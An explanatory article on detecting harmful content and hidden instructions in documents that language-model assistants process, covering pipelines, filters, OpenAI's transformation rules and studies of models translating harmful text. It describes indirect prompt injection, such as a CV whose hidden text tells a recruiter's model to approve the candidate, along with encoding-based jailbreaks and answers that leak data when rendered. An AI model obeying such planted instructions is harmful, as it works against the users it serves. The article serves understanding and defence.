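# Detecting harmful content and hidden instructions in documents processed by language models

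## What is a document-processing pipeline, and where can harm hide in it?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting the next small piece from the words so far, adding it, and repeating. Assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, now translate, summarise, edit and screen documents, often for people who have not read them. The model is one part of a document-processing pipeline, the series of steps that takes in a file, extracts its text, passes the text to the model, and delivers or acts on the result.

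A document can bring harm into the pipeline in two ways. It may contain harmful material, such as extremist propaganda or instructions for making a weapon, that the user wants translated or polished. Or it may contain instructions that someone other than the user planted to steer the model. Both are hard to detect because the text changes form several times between the file and the answer, and people never see most of those forms.

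Take an ordinary file. An employee receives a ten-page PDF report from a supplier and asks the company's assistant to summarise it.

### The supplier's report, step by step

The report enters the pipeline when the employee attaches it or the assistant finds it. Microsoft says Copilot draws on the user's work data (emails, files, chats and meetings), the public web, and anything the user attaches. The employee wrote the request, but somebody at the supplier wrote the report, perhaps with passages pasted in from elsewhere. The employee can open both, though they may not know the assistant is using the report if the assistant retrieved it. According to Microsoft's description of the product's architecture, Copilot reaches only data that the signed-in user has permission to open. This keeps the employee out of the payroll files, but it doesn't restrict who wrote the text Copilot reads. The employee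 has permission to open a stranger's email in their own mailbox, so Copilot can read it too.

The pipeline next extracts the document's text. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the system turns each page into an image, extracts the page's text, and gives the model both. Other routes give the model only the text. The Claude app processes PDFs of up to 100 pages as text and visuals, but PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages as text only. According to OpenAI's *Visual Retrieval with PDFs FAQ*, ChatGPT Enterprise reads both the text and the images in a PDF attached to a chat, but only the text of a PDF stored as a project file.

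What the model receives can therefore differ from the report the employee sees. It may lack a chart, and it may include hidden text, meaning text that software extracts from a file but a person looking at the page does not see. The extracted text is also the first example of intermediate text, which exists only inside the pipeline. The supplier wrote nearly all of it, the extraction software put it in order, and usually nobody looks at it.

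Many pipelines then cut the text into chunks, short segments that they check or retrieve separately. OpenAI's *Vector Stores* gives the current default as 800 tokens per chunk, with 400 tokens shared between neighbours. (A token is the unit in which models handle text, a short word or a piece of a longer one.) At 2,000 tokens a page, within the usual range by Anthropic's figures, the supplier's report has 20,000 tokens and produces 49 overlapping chunks. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, written for an interface that the company scheduled to close in August 2026, describes a system that searches the chunks by keyword and by meaning, ranks the results, and adds at most 20 to the prompt. Twenty chunks cover between 8,400 and 16,000 of the report's 20,000 tokens, depending on how much they overlap, so the model might answer from less than half of the report.

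OpenAI acknowledged that this tool was better suited to searching than summarising. Assistants often pass a short file to the model whole. According to a company help page quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Knowledge file upload limitations*, ChatGPT Enterprise put the first 110,000 tokens of a long document into the prompt and sent the rest to a search index, though that figure may have changed. The employee rarely sees which parts the model received. Splitting a document into chunks also removes context. If the report quotes an abusive letter to condemn it, the letter can end up in one chunk and the condemnation in the next.

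The pipeline now assembles the prompt. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions from the application's developer, then adds the employee's request and the report or its chunks. Three parties wrote this text, and the employee normally sees only one part of it.

If the task is a plain summary, the model then writes the answer token by token. An agent is software that calls a model repeatedly and lets the output trigger tools. If the assistant is an agent, the model may first write a search query or a command, and the result returns as further input. The model's drafts and the tool results are also intermediate text, but a tool result may come from anyone.

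The last stage is display or action. Before showing the model's answer, Microsoft's Copilot looks up more of the user's data, runs safety, security, compliance and privacy checks, and generates commands for the application. The employee then sees the summary, and Copilot keeps the exchange in the employee's chat history. Displaying an answer can itself leak data. In an account of its defences, Microsoft describes answers that made the user's browser send the user's data to an outside server as soon as it rendered them. An assistant with tools can also send messages or run commands with the user's permissions.

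### One sequence of tokens

The pipeline joins the three texts into a single sequence of tokens, which the model receives as its input. Developers mark the parts with role labels or with delimiters around the document, but these markers are also tokens. The model is trained to give them weight, though nothing in the format forces it to. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Microsoft, explains that a model built for one text input therefore cannot tell which source each part of the text came from.

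Older software had a similar weakness, which developers have largely fixed. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and for years attackers typed commands into web forms that expected a name or an address. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the visitor's words to the database separately from the command, so that the database never runs them as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no such separation. He writes that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'", and that every attempt to mark off data imposes a distinction the technology does not contain. He concludes that developers may never fully fix the weakness and should limit what a misled system can do.

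In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed the model itself so that tokens from a document enter it in a different numerical form from tokens of an instruction. The altered models separated the two substantially better and resisted injected instructions better, though the change does not guarantee resistance. Like David C, the survey *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes markers alone as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

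Models can easily lose track of who wrote what, even when nobody is attacking them. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave 20 models 300 editing jobs. Each message contained a request, a pasted text and, on the next line, a casual remark from the user that asked for nothing. Every model sometimes worked the remark into the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. One turned a user's complaint about a bad night's sleep into a line of the technical question it was editing. An extra blank line did not significantly help any model. Explicit markers around the pasted text helped 19 of the 20. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 19.0% to 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-sol's from 32.0% to 11.7%.

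The models mistook the user's words for part of the document. An attacker wants the opposite error, so these rates do not measure how often models obey planted instructions, but they are relevant to why models confuse the two sources. Seventeen models made the error significantly more often when the user's remark suited the pasted material, such as a code comment after code. This suggests that the models judged authorship partly by how the words sounded.

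### Three cases that people confuse

Suppose the supplier's report contains a passage from a bomb-making manual, and the employee asks for a translation of the whole report. Translation is a harmless task in itself, but carrying it out on this material causes harm. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, named this "in-content harm". They compare the model to a human translator, whose professional code may require refusing material that could harm the public, and cite a man whose conviction for supporting Al Qaeda rested partly on translating its books and videos. The comparison assumes that the assistant should refuse as the translator would, but not all companies' rules on transforming harmful text are based on that assumption.

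A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks put a harmful request into a code or a less common language, so that its meaning is readable only after decoding or translation. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), this can work because a model's abilities may extend to forms of text that its safety training never covered. The model can then interpret the request but fail to identify it as one to refuse. A detector has to check at the right stage, because the incriminating words may appear only in text produced partway through processing. Encoded or foreign-language text is weak evidence of an attack by itself, since businesses routinely handle foreign-language files and Microsoft offers a defence that deliberately encodes incoming documents to distinguish them from the user's request.

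With indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that the model reads on a user's behalf. David C's example is a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate, so the recruiter gets the result the applicant wanted instead of an honest score. NIST stresses that the attacker is not the user, and that the user is often the one harmed. Microsoft points out that the instructions can also be fully visible in a plain text file, which is enough when nobody opens it.

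| Case | Who writes the harmful part | Who is harmed | What a detector must recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-content harm | The user, or an earlier author whose text the user supplies | People whom the translated or polished text reaches | Harmful meaning in the material, although the task is innocent |
| Jailbreak through encoding or translation | The user | People against whom someone uses the answer | A harmful request that shows only in the decoded or translated text |
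| Indirect prompt injection | A third party who controls something the model reads | Usually the user | Instructions to the model that the user did not give or endorse |

The cases can overlap, for instance when a third party encodes a planted instruction, but the distinction matters because products divide the work along these lines. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a service that screens prompts for attacks, sorts them by whether the attacker is the user or a third party writing in a document. In-content harm fits neither category, since nobody is trying to subvert the model. If an employee pastes in propaganda and asks for a translation, there is no attack to detect, so catching the propaganda requires a classifier that looks for harmful subject matter.

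### Filters, guard models and the problem of intent

A content filter is a system outside the model that checks input or output and can block it. Microsoft's filter for models on its Azure cloud passes both the prompt and the answer through a set of classifiers. Some rate hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on four severity levels, from safe to high. Others look for jailbreaks and for instructions planted in documents. Like the model, the filter has difficulty telling where a document begins and ends, so the check for planted instructions works only if the developer has marked those boundaries.

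Some filters are guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard series is a widely used example. Guard models can use phrasing and context that a word list would miss, but NIST warns that such detectors can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical states instead of its words. Microsoft's TaskTracker uses this method to detect planted instructions.

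None of these tools directly observes why a user submits a text. A moderator may paste in a post in an unfamiliar language and ask for a translation to check whether it incites violence. A propagandist who wants new readers for the post may make an identical request, so the filter has to infer intent from context. Microsoft's severity scale uses context within the text. It grades a slur quoted directly in a research paper or dictionary as low, and propaganda that calls for violence against a group as high. This helps with scholarly articles but does little for a moderator who pastes in only the post. The moderator can add "I am a moderator", but the filter cannot verify the claim. Who runs the application and what they built it for are better evidence of intent, but this information lies outside the prompt. Microsoft lets some customers adjust their filters to their own use.

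A document can contain legitimate instructions from a third party, such as "please return the signed form by Friday" in a supplier's report. A detector for planted instructions therefore has to judge whether an instruction is meant for the human reader or is intended to redirect the language model.

A detector can miss harmful cases or flag harmless ones, so measuring its accuracy takes two numbers. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common harmful cases are. If ten of 10,000 documents are harmful, a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% catches nine of them but also flags about 100 harmless documents, so only about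 one flag in twelve is correct.

It also matters whether the 1% applies to each file or to each chunk. If it applies to each chunk, and the pipeline flags a file whenever the detector flags any chunk, there are 49 chances to flag the supplier's harmless report by mistake. If the detector's results for each chunk were independent, the pipeline would flag the report 39% of the time. Neighbouring chunks share half their text, so the results are not independent and the true figure would probably be lower, but still far above 1%.

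## Should an assistant translate, summarise or edit harmful text at all?

Measuring a detection rate requires deciding which cases count as harmful, and published standards differ on text that users supply. Suppose a content moderator pastes in a violent group's leaflet and receives an accurate translation. The assistant has probably acted correctly under OpenAI's published rules, but it has failed under the standard that Chu and colleagues apply. A filter that blocks the exchange has therefore caught a harmful case under Chu and colleagues' standard, but has probably raised a false alarm under OpenAI's.

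### How OpenAI's rule changed

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. The first draft, from May of that year, ended its list of rules with an exception for "transformation tasks". The model was to "never refuse" a request to transform or analyse text the user supplied, regardless of the earlier rules. The exception applied only if the result added no significant new information and the user supplied the text itself, in a message or an uploaded file, rather than a web address or a book title.

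Those earlier rules included a ban on instructions for creating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Read literally, the exception required the assistant to translate such instructions for anyone who pasted them in. The exception may have been loosely worded, and OpenAI had not yet used that version of the document to train its models.

The next version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (February 2025), made the exception depend on the type of content. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that version, describes three tiers. Prohibited content consists only of sexual content involving minors, and the assistant may not transform it even when the user supplies it. The assistant may transform user-supplied restricted content, which includes sensitive personal data and information hazards (true information that could help someone cause harm). It may also transform sensitive content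 such as erotica or gore.

OpenAI replaced "never refuse" with an instruction to comply with "limited requests", such as translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, encoding, formatting and improving grammar. The assistant may output only material drawn from the user's own input. It may not refine dangerous details, fill in missing parts, or clarify or correct instructions meant for harmful or illicit activity. A good reason for the request, such as research, does not entitle the user to new disallowed material. The exception to refusal covers only information, so calling a forbidden action a translation does not permit an agent to perform it.

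OpenAI illustrated the rule with two requests. In one, a user wants to know how to ask in German whether cannabis is legal and where to get it, and the assistant should translate the question. In the other, a user uploads an alumni directory and wants a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The assistant should produce it, although it should decline to look up a private phone number for a user. Both are examples of requests that an assistant might needlessly refuse. Neither involves violence, weapons or propaganda, so they give little help with the requests that people disagree about.

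OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented the February update as a commitment to intellectual freedom "without arbitrary restrictions", but the update tightened the rules for transformation tasks.

OpenAI then changed the rank of the transformation exception without changing its wording. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in September 2025 the company renamed the top level of authority from "platform" to "root" and placed it above OpenAI's own system messages. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists the exception as a root rule, which no developer or user can override, so a moderation company cannot instruct the model to ignore the exception's limits. Under the same version, the model should default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict.

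The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the revision reorganises the guidance around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. The release note, as copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions changes to some default behaviours but nothing about transforming harmful text. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The exception has therefore probably survived in substance, but the wording described here is from 2025. Mowshowitz also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model how to handle difficult cases. The examples of the German sentence and the alumni directory have the same weakness.

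### The translators' standard

Chu and colleagues apply the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters (IAPTI) to language models. By their account, the code requires translators to refuse work that would harm the public interest, the law or the profession, and they give weapon production as an example. This duty applies even though the translator's work may be morally neutral in itself.

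A test of harm to the public interest can take purpose into account. Translating a death threat for a court serves the public interest, as does translating a militia's orders for a war crimes investigator. Chu and colleagues make the code stricter, writing that people of good conscience should stop "immediately" on meeting harmful material and report it. Accordingly, under their definition of in-content harm, a model fails if it continues the task and produces a harmful response when it should have refused or stopped. This applies whatever the reason for the request, so translating for a moderator counts as a failure just as translating for a propagandist does.

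The comparison with human translators supports a weaker conclusion. Translators can exercise judgement because they usually know who the client is and can ask what the translation is for. An assistant often has only the text and a one-line request. OpenAI also forbids its assistant to ask users about their intent to decide whether to refuse. It wants the model to assume good intentions when the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer. A human translator working under those conditions would also struggle to follow the IAPTI code.

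Chu and colleagues cite the conviction of Tarek Mehanna, an American who translated texts into English for a website called At Tibyan. A US jury found him guilty in 2011 of providing material support to Al Qaeda. The prosecution presented both the translations and evidence that Mehanna had travelled to Yemen in 2004 to look for a terrorist training camp, and the jury did not have to state which it relied on. When the federal appeals court in Boston upheld the conviction in 2013, it found the evidence about Yemen sufficient and did not decide whether the translations alone would have been enough.

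The trial judge had also told the jury that independent advocacy was not a crime. The translations could count as support only if Mehanna had made them in coordination with Al Qaeda. The case is therefore poor evidence for a rule against translating extremist material as such. Whether the translations counted as support depended on the translator's relationship with the group, which no classifier can determine from the leaflet.

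The disagreement also affects how to read the experiments. Chu and colleagues took their categories of harmful content from OpenAI's moderation system and used OpenAI's moderation model to judge the answers. Three of their nine tasks (translation, polishing and summarisation) rely mainly on the user's text, and OpenAI's exception covers them at least in part. Others ask the model to extend the text or write new posts on the same topic, which the exception does not cover because the model would be adding disallowed material. Chu and colleagues report that translation led to harmful responses about half the time, but OpenAI may have intended its models to give many of those answers. The results for extension and topic writing are better evidence that the models failed by OpenAI's own standard.

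### How much harm does a transformation add?

OpenAI defends the exception by arguing that someone who already has access to a text gains little from having it transformed, so the added risk is minimal, especially since many simpler tools can encode, format, spell-check or translate. It weighs this risk against legitimate uses such as content moderation and annotation (labelling examples to train classifiers).

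Courts, historians and journalists depend on the exception as well as moderators. A court needs to know what a defendant wrote, and a historian of the 1930s will have to translate antisemitic leaflets. A journalist with a leaked manifesto needs to know what is in it before deciding how much to publish. Refusals affect these people most, because their work consists of handling material that they did not write and may find repellent. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gives a related example in which a company may want phishing emails to train a classifier that protects its customers, but a scammer could use the same emails to steal. The model writes those emails from scratch, which the transformation exception would not allow, but the difficulty of judging the user's purpose is the same.

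The argument that the user already has the text is convincing for formatting but weaker for translation. Putting a list of instructions into a table gives the user almost nothing new. A translation is usually meant for someone who could not read the original. Sometimes that person is the user, who has the file but can't read it. Often it is an audience, and Mehanna's translations mattered to the prosecution because English speakers could read them.

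OpenAI says that simpler tools can encode, format, spell-check and translate, but it does not say so of summarising or paraphrasing, which it also permits. Language models do both far better than older software. Even for translation, a strong model will often produce more fluent text than a basic tool. That fluency could matter a good deal to a group that wants to sound native to potential recruits, though it hardly matters to a moderator who needs the gist.

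The model may also improve the harmful text. Chu and colleagues warn that a model asked for a translation may add detail to harmful material from what it learned in training. OpenAI's rule forbids this, but it is hard to follow because every translation and summary involves choices. A good technical translator who notices a mistake in a set of instructions would normally point it out or correct it. If the instructions are for something dangerous, OpenAI wants the assistant to do neither, and so to be less helpful than it would be with harmless instructions. The model can hold back in this way only if it recognises the material as dangerous, so it still needs to detect harmful text even when it is allowed to transform it.

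The argument from access is also less clear in a document-processing pipeline. The exception plainly covers attachments, since the 2024 draft named uploaded files and the alumni directory is a PDF, but it does not allow the assistant to retrieve disallowed content from a reference or title the user gives. If an employee types "summarise the supplier's report" and the assistant finds the file in the company's storage, the employee has given only a reference. Yet the employee could have opened the file and attached it, so the reason for the exception applies equally. OpenAI seems to have written the exception with the open web in mind, and developers of office assistants have to decide what it means for internal files.

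### Three requests

Suppose a man receives a threatening letter in a language he can't read and wants a translation to take to the police. Almost everyone would want the assistant to help. OpenAI's rule allows it, and nothing in the translators' code obviously forbids it, since the police need to understand the threat. Under the definition used by Chu and colleagues, a translation that repeats the threat would count as a failure. In their view, a conscientious person would stop and report the material, but the man wants the translation so that he can report it. The translation also has to be faithful. Under the 2024 draft, the assistant should not change any aspect of a text that the user had not asked it to change. That rule matters here for safety as well as quality, because a softened translation could lead the police to underestimate the danger.

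The person who wrote the letter could make the same request to threaten someone who speaks another language. The translation would then add a great deal, because the victim might not understand the threat without it. If the user reveals this plan, OpenAI's rule against facilitating illicit behaviour requires a refusal, and the transformation exception does not override it. If the user reveals nothing, the assistant can't tell whether the user wrote the letter or received it. Translating is still the better policy, because a refusal would leave a recipient with a threat he can't read, while the sender could use any free translation service.

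Polishing a violent group's recruitment text is different from translating it, although a filter that classifies only the subject matter may not distinguish the two requests. OpenAI's root rule on extremism forbids content that praises, endorses or aids violent extremist agendas. Its example is a request for a pamphlet to convince young people to join ISIS, which the example response in the February 2025 version simply refuses. By October, the response also offers to explain how such pamphlets work and describe the warning signs of radicalisation, but it still does not write one. OpenAI notes that a disclaimer would not make the pamphlet acceptable.

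OpenAI places the extremism rule under sensitive content, which the exception lets the assistant transform, and the permitted tasks include improving grammar. Read literally, these rules would let the assistant correct the spelling in a recruitment leaflet but not make the leaflet more persuasive, since new persuasive passages would be new disallowed content. In practice the two kinds of edit are hard to separate, because correct spelling makes a leaflet look more credible and a request to "make this read better" can cover both.

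Moderators, courts and historians need an accurate copy of the group's leaflet, including its mistakes, so a polished version would be useless to them as evidence. A counter-extremism trainer might want a tidy example, but such cases must be rare. Refusing to polish the leaflet would therefore barely affect legitimate users, while refusing to translate or summarise it would seriously hinder them. This is a better reason for treating the tasks differently than anything in the leaflet itself, and it suggests that a filter should consider the task and the text together.

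The third request is to summarise a weapons manual, and the right response depends largely on the manual. An army's published guide to cleaning a rifle raises no concern. A guide to making a biological weapon falls under OpenAI's red-line principles, under which its models should never be used to help create such weapons. Information hazards are restricted content, so the exception would let the assistant summarise them. But if a summary helped someone build the weapon, two of OpenAI's highest commitments would conflict, and OpenAI instructs the assistant to default to inaction in such cases.

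Between those extremes, a request to "summarise" is too vague to determine whether an assistant should comply. A police officer who finds a manual on a suspect's computer mainly wants to know what it is, what it covers and how seriously to take it. Someone who wants to build the device it describes would prefer a short version of the procedure. A summary contains less information than the original, which supports OpenAI's view that summarising adds little harm. But a summary can be more dangerous than the original if it picks out the steps that matter from a long, badly organised document.

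An assistant asked to summarise a weapons manual can meet most legitimate needs by describing the manual and leaving out the procedure. OpenAI has moved in this direction. Its release notes say that in September 2025 it changed the Model Spec's refusal style to "safe completion", which it expected to make responses near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent. However, partial answers are harder to score. A classifier that flags any mention of the weapon will also flag the careful summary, and a test that counts only outright refusals as safe will count it as a failure.

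### The rule for the model and the rule for the filter

OpenAI says the model will often lack the context to decide whether a user is misusing the exception, so the company may also block specific requests, monitor for unusual activity and respond to reports. A single translated leaflet reveals very little about a user. Monitoring could show that the same account sent two hundred leaflets for one group over a month, which would reveal more, although the account could still belong to a busy moderation team.

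These outside checks need not follow the same rule as the model. A filter may block a translation that the model was right to provide under the Model Spec, even though both are working as their designers intended. The operator has to choose the filter's rule to suit its own users. A company that moderates social media would count a blocked translation of propaganda as a false alarm, while a school might count it as a correct detection. If both test the same filter on the same leaflets, they will report different false alarm rates.

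## How often do models carry out a harmless task on harmful text?

Without a content filter, a model's response to harmful text depends mainly on its training. Researchers noticed early that this training covered some tasks better than others. *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, a paper by Yu Fu and colleagues for the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, reported that models often summarised malicious documents that they refused to translate. The documents were the same, so the difference had to come from the task.

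Two years later, Chu and colleagues had nine models perform nine harmless tasks on the same harmful texts, and translation produced the most harmful responses.

### How Chu and colleagues ran the test

Chu and colleagues wanted texts that the models had not seen in training, so they generated their own. They asked an uncensored model, one trained to comply with every request, for harmful questions in ten categories. They kept 50 questions per category and had the model answer each one five times. OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that labels text by type of harm, flagged 1,357 of the 2,500 answers, and these became the test texts. They average about 311 tokens, less than a page. Two people read 400 of them and judged all 400 harmful.

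The ten categories fall under five subjects: harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Self-harm and sexual content make up 59% of the texts. No category is devoted to weapons manuals or extremist propaganda, although Chu and colleagues introduce the problem with those examples. Some of the texts on hate and violence may resemble propaganda, but the study provides little evidence of how a model treats a bomb-making manual.

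Each model received every text with every task, which gives 12,213 responses per model and about 110,000 in total. The Moderation API labelled each response harmful or harmless.

The main measure is the harmful response rate per task, which is the number of texts that led to a harmful response under that task divided by the number of texts tried. If 695 of the 1,357 translations are harmful, the rate is 0.512. The study also counts how many of the nine tasks led to a harmful response for each text. GPT-5.2 had an average rate of 0.355 across the nine tasks, so an average text led to a harmful response in about three of them (9 × 0.355 = 3.195).

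Every task used the same texts, so each model's number of harmful responses per text should be nine times its average rate. For Llama 3, nine times the average rate of 0.043 is 0.387, but the published number is 0.178. Llama 3 has the lowest score on both measures.

A third measure, groundedness, estimates how much of a harmful response came from the user's text, on a scale from 1 to 5. A low score means that the model supplied much of the content itself.

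### Results by task and by model

These are the averages that Chu and colleagues report across the nine models:

| Task | What the model had to do | Harmful response rate | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Translate the text into traditional Chinese | 0.512 | 4.94 |
| Summarisation | Write a detailed summary in bullet points | 0.400 | 4.96 |
| Explanation | Explain the text with examples | 0.352 | 4.94 |
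| Story writing | Write a story based on the text | 0.325 | 4.75 |
| Polishing | Polish the text | 0.319 | 4.94 |
| Extension | Complete and extend the text | 0.268 | 4.84 |
| Dissemination | Suggest ways to spread the text's content to the public | 0.145 | 4.65 |
| Style writing | Write posts about an invented ethnic group in the text's style | 0.095 | 3.02 |
| Topic writing | Write posts about the same group on the text's topic | 0.071 | 3.19 |

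Harmful translations scored 4.94 out of 5 for groundedness, so the models seem to have added almost nothing while translating. A small language model graded the translations and may have missed a sentence of new detail, but the result gives no sign that translation commonly makes a harmful text worse.

The models also differed widely. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest average rate of harmful responses (0.448), followed by Qwen3 (0.438) and Vicuna (0.432). Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.389, GPT-5.2 0.355 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.217. Gemma (0.118), Llama 2 (0.087) and Llama 3 (0.043) had much lower rates. Qwen3 returned a harmful translation for 95.6% of the texts.

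One model can fail badly on a task even when the average across models is low. Style writing averaged 0.095, but Gemini 3 Pro produced harmful responses for 41.4% of the texts, while GPT-4 Turbo almost never did. Gemini's groundedness score for those responses was only 1.8, which indicates that it invented most of the hostile or violent material about the fictional group. Even someone who thinks models should not refuse translations could regard this as a clear failure, because the user did not already have the resulting text.

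The Moderation API's labels are too inaccurate to support fine comparisons between tasks. Two people checked 600 responses and agreed with the labels about 81% of the time, so roughly one label in five was wrong. The wide gap between translation and polishing probably reflects a real difference, but the gap between story writing (0.325) and polishing (0.319) is too small to interpret.

### Why translation came out worst

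The reversal since 2024 may be largely due to what the researchers measured. Fu and colleagues studied refusals, whereas Chu and colleagues counted harmful outputs. A faithful translation is as harmful as the original, and the Moderation API had already flagged every original, so it was likely to flag the translation if the model complied. Translation's high rate could therefore partly reflect accurate translation. A summary is shorter and more abstract, and a polished version may replace abuse with milder language, so either can fall below the API's threshold even though the model did everything the user asked.

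The texts also differed. In *Cross-Task Defense*, a follow-up paper, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe the danger as long documents, "such as manuals teaching illicit activities". Chu and colleagues used short passages, mostly about self-harm, sex and violence. A model may well recognise a manual as harmful more readily than a graphic description, and document length could change how it handles a summary.

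Chu and colleagues tested translation only into traditional Chinese, so the Moderation API classified Chinese text for this task and mostly English text for the others. If the API performs differently in the two languages, part of the gap between translation and summarisation comes from the classifier.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) avoids the problem of scoring by measuring refusals directly. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues asked five models to translate and summarise 100 disturbing passages from public rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, across French, German, Italian and English. Only two models refused often enough to compare. GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, refused 14.7% of summary requests and 7.0% of translation requests. Llama 3.3 refused 7.2% and 6.4%.

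So GPT-OSS, at least, was less likely to refuse to translate than to summarise, and the reversal is not only due to how Chu and colleagues scored the answers. Llama's difference is too small to add much evidence. The output language affected Llama's refusals more than the choice of task did. It refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% into German. Chu and colleagues tested only one target language, so their rates could have been quite different with another.

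### What happens when the model checks first

A model that translates a hateful text may not have recognised it as hateful, or may have recognised it and continued. Chu and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart with six older models: Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Each model translated the 94 texts in the hate category under three prompts. The normal prompt contained only the text and the task. The second also included an instruction to check the text for violations before starting, and the third included an instruction not to check. People judged the responses because the automatic labels had been unreliable in experiments of this kind.

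Models produced far fewer harmful translations when they were told to check the text for harm first. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a harmful translation of every text under the normal prompt, but of only 27.7% when it had to check first. The other five models fell below 5%. Models nearly always refused texts they judged harmful and translated those they judged harmless. Each model's action matched its judgement in more than 93.5% of cases.

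Telling the models not to check barely changed the results for five of the six, as would be expected if those models were not checking under the normal prompt either. GPT-4 Turbo's rate rose by 0.234, so it had probably been doing some checking without being told to. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models are "unwitting accomplices" because they can distinguish harmful text from harmless text but do not always do so.

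The experiment shows that the models could recognise most of these texts as harmful. It is weaker evidence that they had failed to notice the harm before. A model told to look for violations can also infer that whoever wrote the prompt cares about violations and probably wants it to refuse. Under the normal prompt, the models might have noticed the harm and assumed that the user wanted the task done anyway. The new prompt also included an instruction to think step by step, which the normal prompt did not, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning.

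All 94 texts in this experiment were harmful, so the results give something like a detection rate but no false alarm rate. Before adding such an instruction to a document-processing pipeline, a developer would also have to test it on harmless texts, such as news reports about hate crimes, court judgments and ordinary business files.

Hate was also the category with the fewest harmful responses in the main experiment, averaging 0.883 per text compared with 4.813 for graphic violence. According to the Moderation API, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 had already produced almost no harmful responses to hateful text, so a rate below 0.05 may not be much of an improvement for them. Chu and colleagues did not report this test for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, or for instructions on self-harm, where a successful check would matter more.

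Research on models' internal states offers some support for the idea that a harmless instruction can weaken refusal without erasing the model's information about the harm. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* (2026) reports that neutral instructions made models of several types and sizes less likely to refuse harmful goals. It also reports that in one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, the internal signals for harm and for instructions were partly separate, and neutral instructions shifted the signals connected with refusal. Strengthening the refusal signal measured in prompts without neutral instructions was not enough to restore refusals. The goals in this study were themselves harmful, so the results apply only indirectly to harmless tasks such as translating a harmful document.

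Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied harmless tasks on sensitive text, using Llama 3.1 8B. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal states which of five tasks it was performing, with 99% accuracy by the sixth layer. When the model refused a directly harmful request, its states shifted in much the same direction whatever the request was. When it refused a harmless task because of the text, the shift was smaller and varied with the task. The two kinds of refusal had a similarity of 0.41 at one of the middle layers, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

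If a model refuses translation and sentiment analysis through partly different internal processes, training it to refuse one may not teach it to refuse the other. That would help explain why safety training covers tasks unevenly, although the evidence comes from one small model. Maskey and colleagues also count these refusals as errors. One of their examples is a request to translate a question about making a toxic gas, but Chu and colleagues would want the model to refuse it.

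### Missing training examples or a deliberate choice?

Chu and colleagues suggest that safety training contains too few examples of harmless tasks on harmful text. Developers commonly train a model by having people compare pairs of answers, then rewarding the model for giving the kind people prefer. If nearly all the dangerous examples are direct requests, such as a question about building a bomb, the model learns to refuse requests of that form. It gets little practice handling requests such as "translate this" when the attachment contains the dangerous content.

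To test this, they read 500 examples from a large public collection of such comparisons released by Anthropic and found none that resembled translation. Even if the 500 were a random sample, the collection could still contain up to about six such examples per thousand, which could be many in a large collection. The larger problem is that companies also train their commercial models on private data. A gap in a public collection may explain the behaviour of an open model from 2023, but it reveals little about GPT-5.2.

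*Cross-Task Defense* provides better evidence, because Fu and colleagues changed the training and measured the effect. They built a set of safety examples covering ordinary language tasks and trained Llama models on it, which made the models significantly better at handling dangerous documents. Strengthening safety on the tasks most open to misuse also helped protect the models more generally. A shortage of such examples is therefore a plausible cause of uneven refusals. The training also involved a trade-off between safety and usefulness, which was better in Llama 2 than in the original Llama.

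Another explanation for the results from OpenAI's newer models is that the company may have wanted this behaviour. Chu and colleagues call GPT-5.2 "measurably less safe" than GPT-4 Turbo because its average rate was 0.355, compared with 0.217 for GPT-4 Turbo. The GPT-4 Turbo version they tested dates from April 2024, a month before OpenAI published its first draft rule on transforming text that users supply. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, after the company had told its models to translate and summarise a wide range of sensitive material. If GPT-5.2 followed that rule, we would expect some increase in the rate.

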